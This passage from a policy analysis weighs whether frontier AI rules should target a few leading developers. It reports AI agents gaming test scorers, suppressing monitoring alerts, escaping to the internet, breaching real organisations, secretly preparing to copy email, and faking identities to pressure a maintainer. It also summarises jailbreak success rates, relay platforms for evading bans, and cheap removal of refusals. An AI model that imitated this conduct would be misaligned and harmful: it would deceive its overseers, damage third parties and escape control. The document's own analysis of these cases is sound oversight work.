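| OpenAI agents access non-public data on Australian government websites | June 2026 | August | September, to the Australian government |
| Anthropic models hack three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | End of July, publicly |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this a day later. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. If New York's law had applied, OpenAI would have met its 72-hour deadline, because the deadline runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred or has reasonable grounds to believe so.

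The Australian case is more worrying. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the government in September, a gap of anywhere from a few days to nearly two months. Its agents had accessed the data at least a month before the company noticed. A reporting deadline can shorten the delay in telling the government but not the delay in detecting the access, which depends on how well developers monitor their agents. Monitoring can also fail. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

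Disclosure has since become more frequent. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework under which it would lean towards disclosing incidents even when unsure whether they mattered. It also disclosed six more cases that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. More disclosures can make a company look worse than a competitor that monitors less or keeps quiet, so regulators shouldn't treat a count of incidents as a measure of danger. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI could abandon it.

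### Did developers weaken their own safety commitments?

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments over the past two years. ARI is campaigning for binding federal standards, and it does not say which episodes it means.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of capability. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, because it wanted to avoid slowing down while others carried on. The earlier commitment was meant to hold under that kind of competitive pressure, though a pause by one careful company may do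 little for safety if a less careful one takes the lead. The new version also strengthened disclosure by adding regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap.

The evidence about OpenAI is more ambiguous. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI worked around its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI maintains that it complied. ARI's claim about all three companies is only partly supported without an example for Google.

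Anthropic's change shows a weakness in laws such as SB 53, which bind developers to frameworks they write themselves. A company can usually comply by revising its framework before breaking it, and the threat of penalties gives it a reason to make fewer specific promises. Minimum federal standards, as in the FRONTIER Act, would limit how far it could weaken its commitments. The same competitive pressure is also an argument for regulation, because each company might accept a pause more readily if its rivals had to pause too.

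### Is the US government already holding back models?

ARI also claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In its two examples, both from June 2026, the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily.

The government intervened twice, but one intervention was a request and the other ended within weeks, when officials lifted the export restrictions on Anthropic's models. OpenAI later released new models in September, and President Trump has publicly opposed slowing AI development. The word "regularly" therefore seems too strong, unless there have been other interventions that nobody has made public.

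ARI's argument about the criteria is stronger. Export law does not say how safe a model must be before its developer can release it, and the June executive order lets an official decide which models it covers. Without a stated standard, developers can't plan how to comply, and outsiders can't tell whether an official's decision was fair.

Informal control of this kind is possible only because there are so few companies. An official can call five chief executives, and each has reasons to cooperate, since the government buys their products and controls their exports. This is useful in an emergency, but it also lets an administration favour a friendly company or punish a critical one without leaving much of a record. ARI would instead let named senior officials issue an emergency order to stop a dangerous model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government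 asked a court to extend it, which would require substantial evidence of severe harm.

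## How far does the risk of losing control of AI lie with the leading developers?

Most of the near-term risk of a catastrophic loss of control probably lies with the leading developers. They train the most capable systems, use them before anyone else can, and give them access to valuable code and computers. The incidents of 2026 fit this view, but they are weak evidence about other developers, because the leading ones look hardest for such incidents and publish the most about them. The leading developers' share of the risk will probably shrink as others catch up and more people run capable agents on their own hardware.

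### Why misalignment starts with the developer

Developers shape a model's behaviour in training and can unintentionally give it harmful tendencies. If an agent gets a good score by cheating during reinforcement learning and nobody notices, training makes it more likely to cheat again, a problem known as reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The run contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI thinks the reinforcement may have made that model more likely to use similar methods later.

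Safety training can also have unwanted effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspects but is not sure that this came from training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads.

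Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on users cannot address such faults. Any harmful tendency is already in the model when a user receives it, and the user can do little to detect or correct it. A hospital can check whether a model summarises patients' notes accurately, but it can't easily find out how the model would behave if it came across an administrator's password. Regulating users also makes little sense if the danger is that an AI system might blackmail or defraud them, and it does nothing about harm that occurs before a model has users.

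This argument is convincing about where the fault begins, but users still influence how much harm it does, because they decide what an agent can reach, how long it runs and whether anyone watches it. A company that keeps its bank passwords from an agent limits the possible damage without making the agent better aligned. Ball and Ramakrishnan think safety often depends more on the system around a model than on the model alone. They expect the leading developers to build and control most of the widely used systems for the foreseeable future. If that prediction holds, the risk would stay concentrated, but customers could decide to build more of these systems themselves.

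The risk is also concentrated among the leading developers because a catastrophe would probably require a very capable system. A person who wants to do harm can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, but a misaligned system has to get past people who are trying to stop it, and a weak one would probably fail. The first system able to succeed will probably be among the most capable in existence, and its developer will have it before any customer does.

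### Models at work inside the company

A company may give an internal model more freedom and fewer safeguards than the version it sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, or using a misaligned one to train new models and monitor the company's security. The misalignment could then spread to later models and weaken the checks that might have found it.

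METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this danger between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

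Some features of the study favoured the companies. Each could redact non-public details and could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not central to its assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. The study is therefore more likely to have understated the risk than to have exaggerated it. But it covered only four companies, all leading developers, so it could not show whether agents elsewhere were safer or more dangerous.

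### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The main model in the July intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law whose duties began at release would not have covered it. The trouble had started by 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store during a training run. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet without permission. Staff saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

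METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' conduct between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

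The difficulty of the test contributed, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face even though this didn't raise their scores. Some other agents refused to take part.

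OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It had run the test without many of the protections it gives customers. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If these results are right, a developer can greatly reduce this kind of risk with methods it already has, which supports placing duties on developers.

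But nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the three investigators from METR and Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI, under an agreement that excluded how well its safeguards worked. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and most of their data covered a single week. So they can support OpenAI's account of what the agents did that week much better than its explanation of how the tendency arose in training.

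Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks, and between 13 and 19 July they then gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. But the company began stopping the test runs once it understood what was happening. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, but OpenAI's account describes one cluster, which suggests a more limited incident. The incident was far from a catastrophe, though a more capable group of agents might have been much harder to stop.

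### The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left it on because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

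The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly identified the danger early on but then concluded that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases cannot show whether newer models behave better.

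It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems a fair description of how the models reached the internet, since they did not have to break out and had a reason to think the targets were fictional. The description fits Opus 4.7's conduct less well, because a well-aligned model should stop attacking when it recognises a real company, or at least ask whether that company has agreed to the test.

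Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) adds that the error was Irregular's. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during another of Irregular's tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the model guessed a password for a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into the other systems with login details it found online. Google says Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage.

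The breaches by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models all came from tests run by the same firm, so they are not three independent signs of misalignment. They mainly show that models from several leading developers can break into real companies when their operators fail to contain them. OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence of misalignment because the agents themselves broke through the barriers.

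### A government's test of the same models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, while measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore appears to have taken them in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

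In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. These conditions make the rate a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. AISI also can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

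A law that covered only how developers run their own tests would not have applied to this incident, because AISI was running the models. A duty to assess a model's tendencies before giving it to anyone else could have helped, since Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the two models involved. For misalignment risk to be concentrated in this sense, faults must begin with the covered developers and be correctable there, even if some accidents happen elsewhere.

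### Why the incident record may be misleading

Every incident described so far involved a model from one of the leading developers, usually during training or testing. The same pattern would appear whether the risk was concentrated among those developers or misalignment was common everywhere but only they and a well-equipped government institute looked for it.

The public probably hears about only some incidents, even at the largest companies. Anthropic found its breaches only when it searched old records, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Google confirmed its May incident after the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google had seen no need to announce the incident because it believed its safety checks had worked as intended. None of these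 incidents involved xAI, which was also absent from METR's study. Its models may have behaved better, or nobody may have looked as closely.

The bias could be large. Suppose the leading developers had 20 serious incidents and disclosed half of them, while all other developers had 50, each with a one in 50 chance of being disclosed. The chance that the public had heard of none from the other developers would be about 36%. In that case, the leaders would account for all the known incidents but only 29% of the real ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that having no disclosed incidents is weak evidence that the other developers had few.

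The severity of incidents also matters more than their number. Fifty break-ins by agents that an ordinary administrator can shut down may matter less than one by a system that nobody can stop. The claim that the risk lies mostly with the leading developers therefore depends more on who has the most capable systems than on who has disclosed the most accidents. Very large attacks are harder to hide, because the victim may report them first, as Hugging Face did.

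The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If only the leading developers did this, the public would learn much more about their models but still not know how they compared with other developers' models. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If so, even the leading developers' records would be incomplete.

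### Open-weight models that anyone can run as agents

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have capabilities comparable to its July agents soon. If the best open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, that could happen by early 2027. The more than hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured is reassuring, but it is also a warning, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the protections that produced it.

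For now, this route is more likely to cause local damage than a catastrophe. The July intrusion depended on hundreds of agents using very large amounts of inference compute, which an ordinary user could not afford. But a well-funded company could rent that much, and capable agents might steal it.

Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast, recounted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, puts the danger at the frontier between March and September 2027, and open-weight models might follow about half a year later. This is one executive's estimate, and nobody has shown that rogue agents have caused damage anywhere near that scale. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US aviation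 in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

Frontier rules can still cover a model after its weights are published. If a covered developer trained the model, the law can require tests before release, so the model's risk still counts toward the share the law covers. Publication makes the developer's duties less effective, because the developer no longer controls the model. The share covered falls only when the dangerous model comes from a developer the law does not reach.

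### Systems that combine many agents

Separate agents may also become dangerous when they interact. The cryptographer Matthew Green (quoted in Willison 2026) says that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents as the shared software store did for OpenAI's agents. He argues that if thousands of people each run an agent that reads messages from other agents, the conditions exist for a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers.

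In July, one company owned the test machines and could stop the runs. A worm spreading among personal agents might involve models from several developers and computers belonging to thousands of owners, with nobody able to see the whole pattern. The leading developers could still reduce the risk by training their agents to distrust instructions from strangers, as OpenAI has begun to do. Serious disruption of this kind seems possible with current technology. A catastrophe would probably require agents that spread widely, survive attempts to remove them and control something important. None of the 2026 incidents came close to combining all three.

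### Changes made after release

People who use a model can bring out bad behaviour without retraining it. On 20 October about 40 agents run by the research firm Trajectory Labs began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and confidential test records. Trajectory had asked them for answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

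Training presumably left the model capable of this conduct, but Trajectory's instructions and choice of task helped produce it. Other users could go further by fine-tuning a model in ways that make it less restrained. Regulating Google as a frontier developer would address only part of this problem. Such changes seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe today, because the original model's developer usually already has one at least as capable. They will become more dangerous as the underlying models improve, particularly if users also give the modified agents more money, computing power and access.

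### Less careful developers just behind the frontier

A follower that trains its own model can reproduce every condition that makes the leaders dangerous, including internal use that outsiders cannot see and harmful tendencies formed in training. It may also have fewer safety staff and feel pressure to catch up. None of the published incidents shows how careful these developers are, so the size of this risk is mostly unknown.

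Suppose each of five leading developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe after it reaches a dangerous level of capability. While they are the only ones at that level, they account for all of the risk from developers. If five less careful followers then reach it, each with a 3% chance, the leaders' share falls to about 25%. Each follower's chance could be lower than 3% if they adopted the leaders' safety methods, or higher if they copied only the capabilities.

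This is the most serious objection to treating misalignment risk as permanently concentrated. Followers probably add little catastrophic risk now, because even the leaders' agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust when METR assessed them in early 2026. But followers could add a great deal within a year or so of the leaders reaching a dangerous level, and some would be in countries where American or European regulators could not inspect their internal systems.

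## How far can the leading developers prevent deliberate misuse?

The leading developers can keep many unskilled people from getting dangerous help from models that the developers host themselves. They can do much less to stop skilled or state-backed attackers, who can disguise their purpose or switch to another company's model. They have almost no control over how people use a model whose weights are public. The few-actors argument is therefore weaker for misuse than for loss of control.

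### From the developer to the attacker

Misuse, unlike misalignment, starts with the harmful intention of someone outside the developer, often several steps away. One company trains a model, that company or a cloud provider hosts it, and other businesses build products on it or resell access. The attacker may be a customer of one of those businesses. Only a few companies can train these models, but a huge number of people use them. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for breaches of every kind.

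No regulator could supervise that many users directly. A law aimed at developers instead makes them check for misuse by their users, much as banking law makes banks look for money laundering by their customers. Banks can check only the money that passes through them, and developers can likewise check only the use that passes through their systems. The law's effectiveness against misuse therefore depends on how well these checks work.

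Several intermediaries can stand between a developer and the people using its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, in countries where the company does not offer its Claude models. The platform sent their requests through US infrastructure to get around regional blocks, and hid the content by using a service that does not retain customers' data. Anthropic found the platform in May 2026, when a filter blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

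### What a developer controls while it hosts the model

A developer that hosts its own model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It also monitors accounts, bans some of them, and can limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers. After release, it can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

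Each measure has a different weakness. A model that refuses requests one at a time may miss a project that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. Monitoring can connect those pieces if the developer keeps the records and the attacker sticks to one account. A developer can ban a user only after noticing something suspicious. Restricting access depends least on spotting bad requests, because most people never get the capability, but it also shuts out more honest users than the other measures do.

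The number of bans is a poor measure of success, since one person can open many accounts and some bans fall on users who did nothing wrong. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 of those cases, about 11%.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

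OpenAI decided to release the model but limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the organisations. Even vetted users in OpenAI's trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation.

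For everyone else, much depends on refusals. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, to 8.5%. But refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts give the classifiers and monitors more chances to detect misuse. A finished attack also takes much more than one forbidden answer.

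OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and seemingly unrelated tasks. Fortune reports that the company regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial as well as a public-spirited reason to widen access. But each new organisation with full access gives attackers another set of credentials to steal.

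### Anthropic's biological safeguards

Anthropic took a similar approach in June 2026 by releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant blocks lifted, only to a few trusted partners.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also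 fell short of CB-2, and kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version.

These are Anthropic's judgements about what its own model might do, since nobody can test it on a real attack. They could err in either direction, because Anthropic wants to sell the model but also says that it applies strong safeguards as a precaution where the evidence is unclear. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

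Anthropic published five cases in September that show how its safeguards work in practice. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was limited and mainly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for a reseller's customer. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

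Anthropic's classifier also did little to impede two projects on toxins. It was designed to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. The cases suggest that a filter cannot judge a skilled user's intentions from the text alone. They are weak evidence of weapons programmes, because Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. The company concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

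### How determined users get round the safeguards

Models still sometimes help when they should refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer, and had knowingly given small amounts of support to efforts towards chemical weapons (summarised in Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with novices on computer-based biology tasks, in which 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses despite the safeguards.

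Bans don't last long against an organised group. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the virologists' platform and worked with partners to take down its relay networks, the operator returned within days. Stolen credentials are even harder to deal with, because the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer. Criminals who stole one company's access key used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

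The platform's operator had also built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude refused them. A single careful developer can therefore lose the customer without preventing the harm. This is a good reason to require the same minimum safeguards of every leading developer by law, and there are few enough of them that a regulator could check compliance. At present, developers mostly decide for themselves which safeguards to adopt. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar's complaint that the country is counting on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

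Monitoring can be useful even when blocking fails. Anthropic shared what it learned about the platform with governments and other AI companies, which might not otherwise have heard of the research. In a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### When the weights leave the developer

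These controls all depend on requests passing through the developer's servers, so they don't apply to copies of the weights that others hold. Removing a model's trained refusals is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers have removed protections from a hosted model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can detect the abuse and cut off access.

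Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that fewer people have a copy and the developer may not know about the theft. Safety tests are also much less useful, because they were run before anyone altered the model.

Attackers can combine hosted and private models. Anthropic found that a China-based defence researcher had used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan, and had connected it to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts but could do nothing about the private model or the software already written.

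### What the novice trial found

The value of a safeguard depends on how much help it withholds. The best-controlled evidence for biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with almost no relevant laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked with a harmless virus, without human guidance, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

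The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did this (5.2% of that group), as did five without it (6.6%). On this measure, the models made no detectable difference.

With only nine successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their other results lean towards a modest benefit:

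- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.
- The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

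The study may overstate the danger because the researchers supplied a working laboratory, the materials, and models without safety classifiers, all of which a real attacker would need to find. It may also understate the danger because the models are now more than a year old and most participants were not expert at using them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Transcripts from the trial suggest that better models would have helped more. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamines the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and method before starting the laboratory work. Only 29 people in the AI group used the right pieces and method in their final attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis had implied that 56 people chose the right pieces and only 12 of them succeeded,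 which made poor laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. Among the 29, the success rate was 41%. If all 60 people who got as far as ordering materials had been advised correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice the actual number. That is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models’ mistakes.

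### Beyond complete beginners

AI already helps a great deal with computer-based work. In Zhang's experiment, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better than the novices they were helping. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that need both biology and software skills, and every agent beat the median human expert. One model also wrote scripts that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly. Making a weapon still takes laboratory work as well as accurate answers, but robots could take over some of the manual work that the novices failed at.

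People can also overcome inexperience. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm need only foundational skills.

People with some training may therefore matter more than the beginners in the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university-level biology may gain more from a model because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues did not test such people because they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

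Known plots add little evidence. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that police in India investigated a suspected attempt to make the poison ricin, in which a doctor and others had consulted chatbots, but that it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

Cybersecurity provides evidence from real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI agents stole.

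One group, whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In another case, criminals used agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state services and individuals.

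These cases show that attackers find the models useful, but they don't show how much the attackers would have achieved without them. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, saw only activity on its own platform, and had no comparison group. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which may mean the safeguards on those models work. But Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of the nine months covered, and some misuse could have gone undetected.

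In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The incident shows that a strong model without misuse filters can attempt parts of a real attack by itself. It doesn't show how much a criminal would gain from using such a model, because no human attacker took part.

### Biological and cyber misuse compared

| What the attacker needs | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
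|---|---|---|
| Skill | Agents can do much of the technical work | Laboratory practice and judgement, with more of the planning open to AI |
| Materials | A computer and a model | Equipment, supplies and biological material |
| Access | A connection to the target | Suppliers, a place to work and a means of release |
| After a failed attempt | Try again, often within minutes | Repeat days or weeks of work, with a risk of infection or discovery |

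Experts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低* put the cost of the laboratory equipment and materials needed to develop a biological weapon at tens of thousands of dollars. An AI agent can break into a network by itself, but there is no public evidence that one has obtained biological materials or made a dangerous pathogen unsupervised, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Governments can also intervene at these physical steps, such as when someone orders synthetic DNA.

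A developer's safeguards can remove only the risk that its model adds. If AI help multiplies the number of successful attacks by *r*, perfect safeguards would prevent a fraction (*r* − 1)/*r* of them. That would be 29% if *r* were 1.4, the trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task, and 75% if *r* were 4. If *r* were 4 but the safeguards were 90% effective and only 40% of attackers lacked an equally good model elsewhere, the reduction would fall to 27% (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.4). These figures are illustrative, but they show that the availability of other models can limit prevention more than flaws in the safeguards do.

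For cyberattacks, *r* is probably high among unskilled attackers, because the model supplies most of what they lack. But they have alternatives, including free software that coordinates AI agents to carry out attacks. A filter would also block skills that defenders need. The main benefit of restricting Astra may be to give defenders time. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, defenders with early access have that long to find and repair flaws first.

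For biological weapons, *r* still seems modest among complete novices, though it is probably rising. Few people have a legitimate need for instructions on making a known weapon, so a developer can block those strictly without hindering many legitimate users. Ambiguous research by people who already have laboratories is harder to handle. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted by Digi24, says that in their hands AI amplifies existing expertise. An analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that deterring a state programme is mostly up to governments. Developers therefore have the least control over the attackers best equipped to cause a biological catastrophe. These are also the attackers Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could help significantly.

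## Which dangerous systems would the rules miss?

Frontier rules would miss most open-weight models that catch up with the leaders a few months later, specialised biological models, and many systems that companies build from someone else's model. Chinese open-weight models are the largest gap today. The best of them fall below the laws' thresholds for training compute, and they come from companies that American and European regulators have little power over. Rules on the leading developers would still give governments several months' warning of most new dangers from general-purpose AI.

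### How far open-weight models lag behind

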